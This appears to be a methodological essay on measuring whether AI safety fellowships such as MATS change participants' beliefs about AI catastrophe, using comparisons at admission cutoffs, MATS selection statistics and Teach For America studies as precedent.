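A cutoff closer to the final decision would serve the study better. Each stream produced an ordered list, and somewhere on that list the offers stopped. Researchers could treat that point as the stream's own cutoff and measure everyone's position from it:

position = (rank of the last person offered a place + ½) − applicant's rank

Suppose one stream ranks ten people and makes offers to the top four, while another ranks six and makes offers to the top two. The fourth person on the first list and the second person on the other each get +½, and the people ranked immediately below them get −½. Researchers can then pool the streams and compare people just above zero with those just below it. Nearly everyone above zero would have an offer, so participation would jump many times more there than at the composite gate.

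The comparison would be small, though. Excluding Nanda's, 41 of 46 streams ranked any applicants. Their lists had only 257 places in total, and some applicants appeared on several lists. A stream that made offers to everyone it ranked has no near-miss applicants for comparison. Even if every stream had one applicant who received an offer and one who narrowly missed, there would be only about 40 pairs.

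The difference between adjacent applicants on a short list may also be larger than it looks. The mentor in the example might have thought the first four outstanding and the fifth merely good. Comparing the lists with the composite doesn't help much here. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* covers 25 streams with 5 to 24 ranked people each. The correlation between a stream's order and the composite ranges from −0.60 to 0.88, with a median of 0.20. Mentors may have been looking for qualities that the composite misses, but the figures are weak evidence of that because lists this short produce large correlations in both directions by chance.

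Mentors might also select on beliefs more directly than a rubric does. They interview applicants, and some want a commitment to safety. MATS describes one summer 2026 stream, on controlling untrusted AI systems, as "well-suited to applicants already interested in AI safety". If such a mentor ranked the more worried of two equally skilled applicants one place higher, the people on either side of the cutoff would differ in the belief the study is meant to measure. The baseline survey would show this difference if enough people answered it.

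For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS runs a final match that uses both applicants' rankings of streams and mentors' rankings of applicants. MATS's *Frequently asked questions* explains that someone whom several streams want receives a single offer. An applicant can therefore be below the cutoff on one stream's list and still become a fellow through another. After the match, researchers could set each stream's cutoff at the lowest-ranked person it admitted, and count as near-miss applicants only those who were just below the cutoff on one list and not above it on any other. This works if the match never passes over a higher-ranked applicant who wanted the place, which MATS could confirm.

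The pool should exclude Neel Nanda's MATS stream. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (DMANET, 2025) describes a five-week online programme for about 32 people, from whom he then chose those who would continue. Anyone he turned down at that point had already had five weeks of training, so comparing them with those who continued would measure only what the rest of the fellowship added.

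Comparing the 126 people with offers to the 63 on the waitlist is simpler and uses everyone the mentors ranked. The two groups should differ greatly in how many took part. MATS's *10.0 process & design questions* reports that 108 people had committed to the programme by the time of the analysis, against a planned cohort of 120. Even if all 12 remaining places had gone to the waitlist, about four in five people on it would have missed out.

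The groups differ by more than a narrow margin, which weakens the comparison. Offers went to the applicants mentors liked best, and the odds also varied by track. Among ranked applicants, 73% of those who had chosen the empirical track got an offer, compared with 48% of those who had chosen theory. If theorists are more pessimistic about AI than experimenters, as seems possible, people on the waitlist would start with higher estimates for that reason alone. Researchers could reduce the problem by comparing people within the same track and adjusting for their baselines, but they would be relying on the adjustment to make the groups comparable, which a true cutoff does by itself.

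I would base the main estimate on the streams' lists and use the waitlist to check it. If the two gave very different results, the most likely explanation would be that people high on the lists differ from people low on them in ways that affect their later beliefs.

In all these comparisons, receiving an offer is different from taking up a place. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* points out that visas, location, funding or timing rule some people out regardless of talent. Researchers should keep these people in the group their admission score puts them in. Moving a highly ranked applicant without a visa into the rejected group would make the two groups less alike and mix people mentors wanted with people they did not.

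### Did MATS select on beliefs?

The closest the form for cohort 10.0 came to asking about beliefs was its risk-ranking question, which MATS scored from 0 to 100 for agreement with the reference order. The stated purpose of this and two related questions was to learn whether people were working on AI safety "for the right reasons". MATS reports how applicants fared by their score:

| Agreement with the reference order | Average score | Ranked by a stream |
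|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.5 | 3.8% |
| Second | 57.9 | 5.3% |
| Third | 69.7 | 8.4% |
| Fourth | 81.2 | 10.5% |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 15.1% |

Streams were four times as likely to rank applicants in the highest fifth as those in the lowest. Weighting each fifth's average by the number of people that streams ranked gives a mean of about 77 for ranked applicants, compared with 69 for all applicants. On this measure, the people MATS wanted differed from its applicants as a whole before the fellowship started, which is the pattern admission selection would produce.

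This is still only an association. The composite formula does not include the risk-ranking score, but people who know the field well may both reproduce the reference order and have better research experience. In that case, MATS could have selected purely on experience and got the same table. The relationship was somewhat weaker among people who had reached mentor review. A randomly chosen ranked applicant would have a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 65% of the time in the whole pool and 61% of the time at mentor review. A figure of 50% would mean no relationship. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* tests whether the score helps to predict mentors' choices once the composite is known. The score adds 2.8 points on the same scale, but the margin of error includes zero.

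The score also can't be converted into a catastrophe estimate, because a ranking of risks doesn't show how large they are. Suppose the reference order puts loss of control over AI above its misuse by terrorists. An applicant who gives the first a 1% chance and the second 0.1% agrees with it perfectly, and so does one who gives them 60% and 6%. An applicant who gives terrorist misuse a 50% chance and ranks it above loss of control would lose marks, despite being far more worried than the first applicant. MATS may therefore have selected for higher catastrophe estimates, lower ones, or neither.

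The number of kinds of AI safety activity an applicant listed, such as courses and research programmes, barely predicted whether streams ranked them. Having a referee from an AI safety organisation was a better predictor. Applicants with such a referee had a 12.4-point higher chance of being ranked, if the author means percentage points. The difference may reflect shared concerns, a mentor's trust in a familiar name, or the fact that good researchers in this field have worked with other people in it.

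### Returning applicants and acceptance rates

About 26% of applicants to cohort 10.0 had applied to MATS before. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that streams ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-timers. The author attributes most of the difference to the earlier stages, but the figures for the empirical track suggest that mentors contributed at least as much. About 49% of all returning applicants reached mentor review on that track, compared with 31% of first-timers, a ratio of 1.6. Of those who reached it, streams ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-timers, a ratio of 1.8.

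Returning applicants may have improved, learned how to fill in the form, or come close last time and felt encouraged to try again. For a study of beliefs, the reason matters less than how many of them there are. An applicant on their third attempt has probably been reading about AI safety for a year or more, so their baseline answers already reflect some of what they did in response to earlier rejections. And because MATS encourages people to reapply, someone narrowly rejected this year has a good chance of becoming a fellow next year, possibly before they receive the follow-up survey. Researchers should ask about previous applications at baseline, and analyse first-time applicants both separately and together with the rest. The form for cohort 10.0 had a question about whether people had applied before, but not about which cohort they had applied to or how far they had got.

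Competition for places at MATS has grown since summer 2022, when it opened applications to all and accepted about a third of applicants. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports 98 fellows from 1,454 completed applications, a rate of 6.7%. For summer 2026, MATS received 2,210 applications, including duplicates, for 120 places, a rate of 5.4%.

The last two rates are hard to compare because completing an application used to take more work. For winter 2026, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29*, people had to fill in a general form and apply to at least one stream before MATS would consider them. For summer 2026, the general form alone counted as a completed application. The summer 2025 rate was only 4.3% when measured against everyone who completed the first stage, so MATS may have become slightly less selective since then.

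A lower acceptance rate gives researchers more rejected applicants to survey, but few of the additional ones will be near the cutoff. If applications doubled and the number of places stayed at 120, mentors' lists would stay about the same length, so the comparison between applicants just above and just below the last offer would gain almost no one.

### Absolute bars

MATS has a fixed number of places, so an applicant's chance depends on who else applies. A programme can instead set an absolute bar, admitting everyone who meets a standard fixed in advance. The first screen in cohort 10.0 used such a bar. The language model removed every applicant below a minimum standard, and 90.4% passed.

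An absolute bar can suit this kind of study well. The programme makes offers to everyone above the bar and nobody below it, so participation jumps sharply at the bar, and there is no waitlist to reduce the jump. The number of people near the bar also grows with the number of applicants, which doesn't happen in a programme limited to 120 places.

The main danger is that reviewers know the pass mark. If it is 70 out of 100, a reviewer who likes an applicant on 69 can find another point for them. The applicants on 70 would then include more favourites than those on 69, perhaps chosen for their evident concern about AI. A programme can prevent this by having reviewers score each part of an application separately and letting someone else add up the total. Researchers also can't use the pass mark if reviewers record only a pass or a fail, because they can't then tell applicants who nearly passed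 from those who scored far below it.

BlueDot would be the most attractive place to look for a fixed admissions bar because its courses are large. It rejects more than half of its applicants, but either a fixed bar or a limit on places could explain that. A bar is plausible because an online course can usually add a discussion group for more good applicants if it can find a facilitator. I have found no account of how BlueDot's reviewers score applications, so I don't know whether it has a usable cutoff. Someone planning a study would need to ask for the scores from a past round and check whether the share of people admitted jumps at a particular score.

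The previous edition of AI Safety Camp received 405 applications, or about 13 for each of its 32 projects if each person applied to one. If every project picks its own team and records a ranking of its applicants, the camp has 32 small cutoffs, which researchers could pool as they could those of the MATS streams. Without rankings there are no cutoffs, and the camp would have to start ranking applicants before it could take part in this kind of study.

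## Comparing applicants just above and just below the cutoff

Donald Thistlethwaite and Donald Campbell introduced regression discontinuity, the comparison of people just above and just below a cutoff, in a 1960 study of merit awards. Cook, in *Waiting for Life to Arrive*, dates Campbell's invention of the design to 1958. Students who win awards differ from other students in ability and probably in ambition, so a plain comparison of the two groups is a poor measure of the award's effect. But the award depended on a test score, so Thistlethwaite and Campbell could compare students on either side of the cutoff. They looked at attitudes and career plans as well as academic results, so their study is fairly similar to one about fellowships and beliefs. They presented the method as a substitute for an experiment randomly assigning the award among students near the cutoff.

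Comparing only cases near a cutoff can give the opposite result from comparing all cases. Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik (2019), in *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs*, reanalyse data on 2,629 Turkish municipalities, some of which elected a mayor from an Islamic party in 1994. By 2000, fewer young women had finished high school in those municipalities than in those with secular mayors. Among close elections, however, more young women had finished where the Islamic party barely won than where it barely lost. The results probably differ because places with strong support for Islamic parties also differed in other ways that affected girls' schooling. Comparing all alumni with all rejected applicants could mislead in the same way.

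### The smoothness assumption

Let x be an applicant's admission score minus the cutoff. As before, Y₁ is a person's later estimate if they take part, and Y₀ is their later estimate if they don't. Suppose for now that everyone at or above the cutoff takes part and nobody below it does. Researchers then observe Y₁ only when x ≥ 0 and Y₀ only when x < 0, so they can observe both at nearly the same score only around x = 0.

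The method assumes that without the programme, average later estimates would change smoothly through the cutoff. They can rise or fall with the admission score, as long as they don't jump at the exact point where offers begin. If the same is true of average estimates with the programme, then

effect at the cutoff = (average Y as x approaches 0 from above) − (average Y as x approaches 0 from below)

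Nobody can check this assumption directly, because Y₀ is unobserved above the cutoff. It is plausible mainly because admission scores depend a good deal on luck. A different reviewer, or the same reviewer on a different day, might have given an applicant one mark more or less. Applicants can influence whether they score about 50 or about 70 out of 100, but they have little control over whether they score 69.9 or 70.1.

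The assumption can hold even if selectors strongly reward concern about AI risk. Imagine a programme that marks applicants out of 100, gives up to 20 of those marks for concern, and admits everyone on 70 or more. Applicants on 80 will tend to be more worried than applicants on 60, both before and after the programme. Suppose average estimates rise by 0.2 percentage points with each mark. The difference in marks between applicants on 69.8 and 70.2 would then account for an average gap of only 0.08 points in their estimates, which is too little to make the comparison at the cutoff unfair.

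The comparison is unfair if selectors use concern to decide whom to admit near the cutoff. They might reread every application scoring between 68 and 72 and admit the people who sound most worried. Average concern would then jump at the cutoff, and so would later estimates, even if the programme had no effect.

If the programme vetoes some applicants with scores above 70 for seeming unconcerned, researchers can still count them in the group above the cutoff. That group then still contains worried and unworried applicants in the usual proportions, and the only drawback is that fewer of its members take part.

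The findings apply to applicants near the cutoff. The programme's effect may be different for the strongest fellows, who score far above it.

### From admission scores to a jump

The first step is to subtract the cutoff from each applicant's admission score to get x. In the imaginary programme, where the cutoff is 70, an applicant who scored 73 has an x of 3 and one who scored 64 has an x of −6.

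Researchers then choose a bandwidth, which is how far from the cutoff an applicant can be and still be included. A bandwidth of 10 marks includes everyone from 60 to 80. A narrower bandwidth keeps only the most comparable applicants, but there are fewer of them, so the result is noisier. A wider one includes more applicants, but the relationship between scores and beliefs may curve over the longer range, so a straight line may fit it poorly. Most software picks a bandwidth that balances these two errors and gives more weight to applicants closer to the cutoff.

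Within the bandwidth, researchers fit one straight line to the later estimates on each side:

above the cutoff: Y = a₊ + b₊x

below the cutoff: Y = a₋ + b₋x

Each line equals a at the cutoff, because x is zero there. The jump in later estimates is therefore a₊ − a₋. If a₊ is 27.0% and a₋ is 25.5%, the jump is 1.5 percentage points.

Comparing simple averages would overstate the jump. If estimates rise by 0.2 points per mark and applicants are evenly spread over the bandwidth, those above the cutoff average 28.0% and those below it average 24.5%. This gap of 3.5 points is more than twice the jump, and the extra 2 points arise only because higher scorers were more worried anyway.

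The last step is to calculate the margin of error. Straight lines only approximate the true relationship, and the bandwidth that gives the best single estimate usually leaves some error from curvature, which an ordinary 95% interval doesn't account for. Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik recommend a robust interval instead. To calculate it, researchers estimate the error from curvature, shift the interval to correct for it, and widen the interval because the correction is uncertain. The original estimate may therefore not be at the centre of the interval. The free package rdrobust does all of this in the statistical software most researchers already use.

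Fitting a line on each side of the cutoff requires a fair number of applicants on both. With only a few dozen people near the cutoff, researchers can instead treat a narrow window around it as though a lottery had decided who got in, and compare average later beliefs on the two sides. Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik (2023) call this local randomisation in the second part of *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs*. The usual version requires that the admission score have no relation at all to later beliefs inside the window, which is a stronger assumption than smoothness. They suggest widening the window only as long as applicants on the two sides have similar pre-decision characteristics.

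### When the cutoff does not settle who takes part

At a fuzzy cutoff such as MATS's gate, some people just above the line never take part and some just below it do. The jump in later estimates then understates the programme effect, because it averages over people whose participation did not depend on the cutoff. Researchers correct for that by dividing by the participation jump:

programme effect = jump in later estimates / participation jump

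Suppose later estimates average 27.0% just above the cutoff and 25.5% just below it, while participation rises from 10% to 60%. Then

(27.0 − 25.5) / (0.60 − 0.10) = 1.5 / 0.5 = 3 points

The reason for dividing is easier to see when the applicants are split by what they would do on each side of the cutoff. Nobody can observe this split in practice, but one version that fits the figures is:

| Applicants near the cutoff | Share | Average later estimate if just above | Average later estimate if just below |
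|---|---|---|---|
| Take part only if above the cutoff | 50% | 27% | 24% |
| Take part either way | 10% | 35% | 35% |
| Take part in neither case | 40% | 25% | 25% |
| Everyone | 100% | 27.0% | 25.5% |

Only half of these applicants are compliers, the statistical term for people whose participation depends on which side of the cutoff they fall. The programme raises compliers' estimates by 3 points, which raises the overall average by 1.5 points. The 3-point effect applies only to compliers at the cutoff. The determined 10% who get in regardless might respond quite differently, but we can't learn this from the comparison because they take part whichever side they are on.

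Comparing everyone near the cutoff who took part with everyone who did not would give too large a gap. In the table, with equal numbers on each side, participants would average 29.3% and non-participants 24.6%, a gap of 4.7 points instead of 3. Most of the excess comes from the determined 10%, who were more worried to begin with and all took part.

Cattaneo and colleagues demonstrate the formula on a Colombian programme that paid university tuition for high-achieving students from poor households. Students qualified if their household scored below a cutoff on a wealth index. About 62.5% of those who barely qualified took the money, and nobody who barely missed the cutoff received it. Enrolment at the universities covered by the programme was 26.9 percentage points higher among students who barely qualified. Dividing 0.269 by 0.625 gives an effect of 43 percentage points for students who took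 the money because they qualified. These two estimates used different bandwidths. Cattaneo and colleagues prefer using one bandwidth for both, so that both estimates are based on the same students, and doing so gave almost the same answer.

Dividing requires two further assumptions. One is that nobody takes part only because they fell below the cutoff. This could fail if, for example, a student who would have turned down a summer place to finish a degree is rejected, reapplies out of stubbornness and joins in the winter. A few such students would do little harm to the estimate.

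The other assumption, that an offer affects later beliefs only by leading people to take part, is more worrying because it may be false for a prestigious fellowship. Someone whom a respected safety organisation has picked out of 2,000 applicants may take the field's concerns more seriously even if they never attend. Someone it turned down may decide that those concerns are exaggerated. Suppose the offer alone raised later estimates by half a point among everyone just above the cutoff. Only 1 point of the 1.5-point jump would then come from taking part, and the true programme effect would be 1 / 0.5 = 2 points. The formula would still give 1.5 / 0.5 = 3 points, because dividing by the participation jump also enlarges the offer's direct effect.

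Researchers can test whether the offer itself changes beliefs by looking at applicants who rarely take part even when accepted, such as those who need a visa that rarely arrives in time. This requires an application form that asks everyone about visas. If these applicants' later estimates jump at the cutoff, the offer is changing beliefs by itself. The group would usually be small, so this check can reveal a large direct effect but can't rule out a modest one.

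If the direct effect remains a concern, researchers can report the undivided 1.5 points as the effect of landing just above the cutoff. That result doesn't depend on how an offer works. It is less useful for learning what the fellowship itself does, but it may matter more to a funder deciding whether a programme should make more offers.

### Two uses for the baseline

A programme can't change an answer that an applicant gave before hearing its decision, so baseline estimates should not jump at the cutoff. Researchers can test this by repeating the calculation with the baseline estimate in place of the later one. If applicants just above the cutoff were already 2 points more worried than those just below it, a later gap of 1.5 points would be no evidence that the programme changed anyone's mind.

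The test should compare everyone just above the cutoff with everyone just below it, whether or not they took part. Participants may well have started out more worried than non-participants, as in the table, even if nothing is wrong with the cutoff. The test also works only if applicants answer before the decision, since a rejection could change their answers.

Passing the test is weaker evidence when few people are near the cutoff. For example, an estimated baseline jump of 0.5 points with an interval from −4 to 5 would pass because the interval includes zero. But the existing gap could still be as large as 5 points, about three times the 1.5-point jump in later estimates. Researchers should report the interval and state the largest gap consistent with it.

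Running many such tests causes the opposite problem. If researchers test 20 traits, such as age, degree and nationality, one will probably fail by chance. Cattaneo and colleagues found no significant jump in any of the five traits they reported for the Colombian students. At a Canadian university that put students on academic probation for low grades, one trait in five did jump. Students just on the probation side had attempted about a tenth of a credit more in their first year, which is unlikely to explain much. In a study of catastrophe estimates, the baseline estimate matters most, so researchers should name it in advance as the main test.

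The other use of the baseline is to reduce noise. Applicants differ enormously in how worried they are, and most of that variation has nothing to do with the programme. Researchers can remove much of it by adding the baseline to the equation:

Y = a + J × A + b × x + d × A × x + g × B

Here A is 1 for applicants above the cutoff and 0 for those below it, B is the baseline, and J is the jump. The term with d lets the line have a different slope on each side. The number g is how much the later estimate tends to rise with each extra point of baseline.

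The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between people's baseline and later estimates. The spread that remains after adjustment is

remaining standard deviation = original standard deviation × √(1 − ρ²)

If later estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points and their correlation with earlier estimates, ρ, is 0.7, adjusting for the earlier estimates reduces the standard deviation to about 18 points. This improves precision roughly as much as doubling the number of applicants, and it requires one extra question.

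Subtracting each person's baseline from their later estimate is a cruder way to do this. If both surveys have the same spread, the changes have a standard deviation of

25 × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

which is about 19 points when ρ is 0.7. When ρ is 0.4, it is about 27, so subtracting the baseline would make the comparison noisier than ignoring it. That could easily happen over a year of dramatic AI news, or if people answer carelessly. The equation avoids the danger because researchers estimate g from the data instead of fixing it at 1.

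Adjusting for the baseline cannot make a comparison valid if it has failed the baseline test. Cattaneo and colleagues write in their guide's discussion of fuzzy cutoffs that adjustment can improve precision but can't "fix" a design in which the two sides already differed. If selectors moved worried applicants above the cutoff, the adjustment would remove part of the resulting gap, but those applicants might also differ in ways nobody had measured, such as having more friends in the field or being quicker to accept new arguments for pessimism.

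### Reviewers who move favourites over the line

If reviewers know the cutoff and often add a point to get their favourites over it, unusually few applicants will score just below it and unusually many just above. The density test checks for this pattern by comparing the number of applicants close to the cutoff on each side.

Students at the Canadian university went on probation if their grade average fell below 1.5 or 1.6, depending on the campus. In the data that Cattaneo and colleagues examined, 208 students had exactly the average they needed to avoid probation and 67 were one hundredth of a grade point short. If students were equally likely to land on either side, a split this uneven would practically never happen. Some students may have appealed their grades, but the cause might also be arithmetic, since some averages are more common than others when a student has taken only a few courses.

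Admission scores built from whole-number rubric marks can also cluster at certain values. Before concluding that anyone manipulated scores around a cutoff of 70, researchers should check whether 70 was also a common score in a year with a different cutoff.

Passing the test doesn't prove that reviewers didn't move applicants across the cutoff either. The Canadian data passed a version that compares the smoothed distribution of scores on each side, with a p-value of 0.082 against the usual 5% threshold, despite the imbalance right at the cutoff. And if a reviewer raises one applicant from 69 to 71 and lowers another from 71 to 69, the counts don't change. The baseline test is more likely to detect such a swap, at least if reviewers favoured people for their concern about AI.

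Preventing manipulation of the scores is better than relying on either test to detect it. Dobbie and Fryer (2015), in *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes*, studied applicants to Teach For America. Interviewers scored the applicants months before the organisation knew how many places it would have, so they could not have known who would end up near the cutoff. A density test on the scores found no sign of manipulation (p = 0.551).

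A programme that lets reviewers change scores should keep the originals so that researchers can use them throughout the analysis. An applicant whom reviewers raised from 69 to 71 then counts as someone who scored below the cutoff but took part anyway. Such favouritism shrinks the jump in participation at the cutoff, but it no longer creates differences between the applicants on either side.

### Tied scores and late cutoffs

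Scores are often coarser than is ideal for this method. If a programme marks applicants from 0 to 20 in whole numbers, 2,000 applicants share only 21 scores, and the straight lines are in effect fitted to a few average values on each side of the cutoff. Cattaneo and colleagues warn that fitting lines to tied scores is roughly like having one observation for each distinct score. The Canadian data had only 429 distinct scores for 40,582 students, but that was still enough. Fitting lines to the 429 averages gave an effect of 0.246 grade points, close to the 0.224 from the individual students.

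With only 21 possible scores, researchers would be safer comparing applicants with the highest score below the cutoff to those with the lowest score above it, as in local randomisation. They would have to assume that one mark out of 20 makes no difference to what people will believe a year later. That assumption is doubtful if selectors reward concern about AI, and the baseline test then becomes essential. A weighted composite like the one MATS uses can take hundreds of values even if reviewers mark each part in whole numbers, so coarseness should be less of a problem there.

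Ties at the cutoff are a separate problem. Suppose 12 people share the last qualifying score and only four places are left. If the programme draws lots, the result is a small randomised experiment. If reviewers reread the 12 applications and pick four, those four probably differ from the others. Researchers should then keep all 12 on the same side of the cutoff or exclude them all, rather than split them by who got in.

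Selectors can also introduce bias without changing any scores, by choosing the cutoff after they know who is near it. Suppose a committee plans to admit 30 fellows but admits 31 because it very much wants the applicant ranked 31st. If it wanted that applicant for their evident commitment to safety, a comparison with the applicant ranked 32nd, for whom it did not make room, is biased. The density test can't detect this, because no scores changed.

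Setting a cutoff after scoring is harmless when capacity alone decides it, as when MATS sent roughly the top 600 empirical applicants to its mentors. The committee's programme can avoid the problem by writing down the number of places before anyone sees the ranking. Researchers can then use the planned line, between 30th and 31st, as the cutoff. The favoured 31st applicant counts as someone below the cutoff who took part, which the formula for a fuzzy cutoff accounts for.

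### Mentors with separate cutoffs

Researchers would have to pool the mentors' lists at MATS, which is the usual way to handle separate cutoffs. *Extrapolating Treatment Effects in Multi-Cutoff Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2018) lists more than 30 studies with several cutoffs, most of which put the scores on a common scale and combined them. The result is an average across the streams that gives more weight to those with more people near their cutoff.

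Pooling applicants from different streams can create a gap between those above and below the cutoff even when the programme has no effect, because streams may attract different kinds of people. Suppose two streams each have five applicants near the cutoff. Everyone in the first stream gives an estimate of 40%, and one of the five is above the cutoff. Everyone in the second gives 20%, and four of the five are above it. When the streams are pooled, the people above the cutoff average 24% and those below it average 36%, which wrongly suggests that the programme makes people much less worried. Researchers avoid this by comparing applicants only with others in the same stream and then averaging the differences.

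Ranked lists also make the density test useless. Every list has exactly one person in fourth place and one in fifth, so the counts on both sides of the cutoff will look normal however the mentor chose the order. Only the baseline test could reveal that mentors favour worried applicants. The number of places each mentor had at the start is worth recording for the same reason as the committee's 30.

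Researchers must also avoid treating one applicant's places on two lists as two independent people, or the interval will be too narrow.

### A weak participation jump

The programme's effect is the jump in later estimates divided by the jump in participation, so a small jump in participation magnifies any error in the jump in estimates. If the jump in estimates has a margin of error of 1 point and participation jumps by 50 percentage points, the margin on the programme's effect is about 2 points. At MATS's composite gate, passing raised a borderline applicant's chance of an offer by roughly 9 percentage points, so the margin would be about 11 points. An estimated effect of 3 points, plus or minus 11, would not show whether the programme raised or lowered applicants' estimates.

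The ordinary formulas for the interval also stop working when the participation jump is uncertain, because the denominator might be close to zero. Researchers measure the jump's strength with the F-statistic, which in the simplest case is the jump divided by its standard error, squared. A jump of 0.50 with a standard error of 0.08 gives an F of 39, while a jump of 0.09 with a standard error of 0.03 gives 9. Cattaneo and colleagues cite a minimum of 20 or more for regression discontinuity, at least twice the traditional rule of thumb of 10.

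Researchers should therefore check participation first, which they can do from the programme's records without surveying anyone. If the jump in participation at the cutoff is weak, the guide recommends reporting only the jump in later estimates, without dividing it by the jump in participation. A programme considering a study could avoid a year of follow-up by checking a past round first.

### Choosing the analysis in advance

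The choice of bandwidth can change the estimate substantially. In the Colombian study, fitting lines to students within about 9 points of the wealth cutoff gave a jump in enrolment of 26.9 percentage points, while comparing only the 119 students closest to the cutoff gave 17.1. After dividing by the jump in participation, the two methods gave effects of 43 and 30 points. Both effects are positive and large, so the difference matters little there. But a fellowship's effect on catastrophe estimates might be 2 or 3 points, and lowering that estimate by a third could keep anyone from noticing the effect.

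An analyst who wants a particular result can also choose among three bandwidths, two scales (percentage points and log-odds), and two ways of treating waitlisted applicants, and can adjust for the baseline or not. These choices give 24 versions of the same study. They overlap heavily, but the chance that at least one of them shows an effect that isn't there is well above the 5% that a reader would assume. Even an honest analyst can easily come to believe that the version with the clearest result is the most sensible one.

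Preregistration limits this freedom. Researchers publish a dated plan before they see the results, then follow it or explain where they departed from it. *Protocols for Observational Studies* (2024) applies written protocols to regression discontinuity. For a fellowship study, the plan should fix the wording of the question, the cutoff, the definition of taking part and the rule for choosing the bandwidth. It should also name one main result and one scale. Researchers can also commit to reporting the estimates at half and double the chosen bandwidth. If the estimate changes sign between them, the main result deserves little confidence.

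The plan has to come early, because a programme already holds its applicants' scores. If it also collected the follow-up answers, its staff could easily run the analysis first and share the data with outside researchers only if they liked the results. A programme can avoid suspicion of this by giving the researchers a copy of the scores on the day it sends out decisions and letting them collect the follow-up answers.

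## Belief change measured at the Teach For America cutoff

No AI safety programme has published a comparison at its admission cutoff, but researchers have made several at Teach For America (TFA), an American non-profit that recruits recent graduates to teach for two years in schools in poor areas. In 2010 TFA had more than 46,000 applicants for just over 4,000 places. It hopes to change what its recruits believe about unequal schooling, but people who already care about it are presumably the most likely to apply. As with AI safety programmes, this makes it hard to tell whether alumni held their beliefs before they joined or formed them because of the programme.

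### A cutoff that nobody knew in advance

Applicants who reach TFA's final round teach a sample lesson, join a group discussion, complete a written exercise and sit a personal interview. Interviewers mark them on several qualities, including perseverance, critical thinking and commitment to TFA's mission. In 2007 TFA began combining these marks into a weighted admission score to predict how well each applicant would teach. It used the score as a guide when selecting applicants until that year's places were filled, so the cutoff changed from year to year. *How Teach for America Affects Beliefs About Education* (Conn, Lovison and Mo, 2020) reports that neither applicants nor programme staff knew the cutoff.

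Dobbie and Fryer, who ran the first of these studies, didn't know the cutoff either. They tried every possible cutoff for the 2007 applicants in steps of 0.0001 and kept the one that best predicted who received an offer. This search couldn't bias the results towards a particular answer, because it didn't use any data on what people later believed.

TFA reviewed applications near the cutoff a second time, so a high score helped but didn't guarantee a place. Dobbie and Fryer classified applicants as above or below the cutoff by their original scores, so the second review only made the cutoff less sharp. About a fifth of the people TFA selected turned down the offer. Scoring just above the cutoff rather than just below it raised the chance of an offer by 42 percentage points and the chance of completing the two years by 36.

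### Very large effects in the first study

Dobbie and Fryer surveyed the 2007 applicants in 2010 and 2011, roughly a year after those who joined had finished teaching. The survey had 87 questions and took half an hour, and everyone who completed it entered a lottery for $5,000. Of the 2,573 people who had taught, 39.8% responded, compared with 26.6% of the 4,795 who had not. In the second group, emails alone had produced a response rate of 14.1%, and phone calls raised it to 26.6%.

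The table compares their estimates of the programme effect with the simple gap between all respondents who taught and all who did not, both in percentage points.

| Outcome | Simple gap | Effect at the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Believes poor children can compete with better-off ones | 25.7 | 44.6 |
| Believes the achievement gap is solvable | 19.0 | 35.5 |
| Believes teachers matter most to students' success | 35.6 | 38.2 |
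| Strongly disagrees that teachers can do very little | 26.8 | 65.0 |
| Share of minority students who could be expected to finish college | 14.2 | 22.4 |
| Works in education | 37.9 | 43.3 |

Teaching also raised racial tolerance by 0.8 standard deviations on an Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair black and white faces with good and bad words. Dobbie and Fryer detected no change in people's stated racial attitudes. They also detected none in political beliefs, but could not rule out moderate effects there.

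Every effect in the table is larger than the simple gap, the reverse of what selection would normally produce. Borderline recruits may have changed more than stronger ones, or the estimates may be too high. The 65-point effect looks especially doubtful. About 53% of respondents below the cutoff already strongly disagreed that teachers can do very little, and adding 65 points gives 118%. The effect is still possible because it applies only to people whose participation depended on the cutoff, and they may have started well below 53%. But it would mean that practically all of them ended up strongly disagreeing.

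*The Impact of Youth Service on Future Outcomes* (Dobbie and Fryer, 2011), an earlier version of the study, reported even larger effects. The 65-point effect was 84.5 points, and the gain in racial tolerance was 0.98 standard deviations. The effect on an index of involvement in education was 1.88 standard deviations, about twice the figure published in 2015. Between the two versions, Dobbie and Fryer changed their definition of taking part from accepting a placement to completing the two years, and the response rates they reported also changed. The main effects kept their direction, so their direction is more trustworthy than their size.

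The 2011 version also warned that the response rate was too low to rule out either positive or negative effects, allowing for every way nonrespondents might have differed. The 2015 version says more mildly that respondents may still differ in unobserved ways. There is some evidence against a serious problem. The response rate did not jump at the cutoff (p = 0.921), and respondents on the two sides were similar in sex, race and financial need, although those just above it had lower college grades. Their scores for commitment to TFA's mission, the closest thing in the data to a measure of baseline belief, were also similar.

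### Smaller shifts among seven years of applicants

*When Do the Advantaged See the Disadvantages of Others?* (Mo and Conn, 2018) drew on many more applicants. In October 2015, Mo and Conn invited 91,752 finalists from the 2007 to 2013 cohorts to take a survey, which stayed open for six months. Overall, 21.1% completed it, with rates of 27.1% among those who had taught and 17.9% among those who had not. Conn and colleagues used the same survey to study views on education policy.

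The difference in response between the two groups shrank to 1 or 2 points at the cutoff, which could easily have been chance. Mo and Conn helped keep it small by using the email addresses from people's original applications, even though TFA had newer ones for its alumni. Mo, John Holbein and Elizabeth Mitchell Elder later studied voter turnout among TFA applicants in *Civilian National Service Programs Can Powerfully Increase Youth Voter Turnout* (2022). They used public records of turnout, which avoids survey non-response, and found that teaching through TFA raised turnout. A study of catastrophe estimates can't do the same, because there is no public record of what people believe about AI.

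Participation jumped at the cutoff by about 25 percentage points in Mo and Conn's analysis and about 30 in Conn and colleagues' analysis, perhaps because they used different bandwidths. The formula for a fuzzy cutoff divides the difference in outcomes between the two sides by this jump, so a jump of 30 points multiplies the difference by a little more than three. A reported effect of 10 points therefore rests on a difference of about 3 points between people just above and just below the cutoff.

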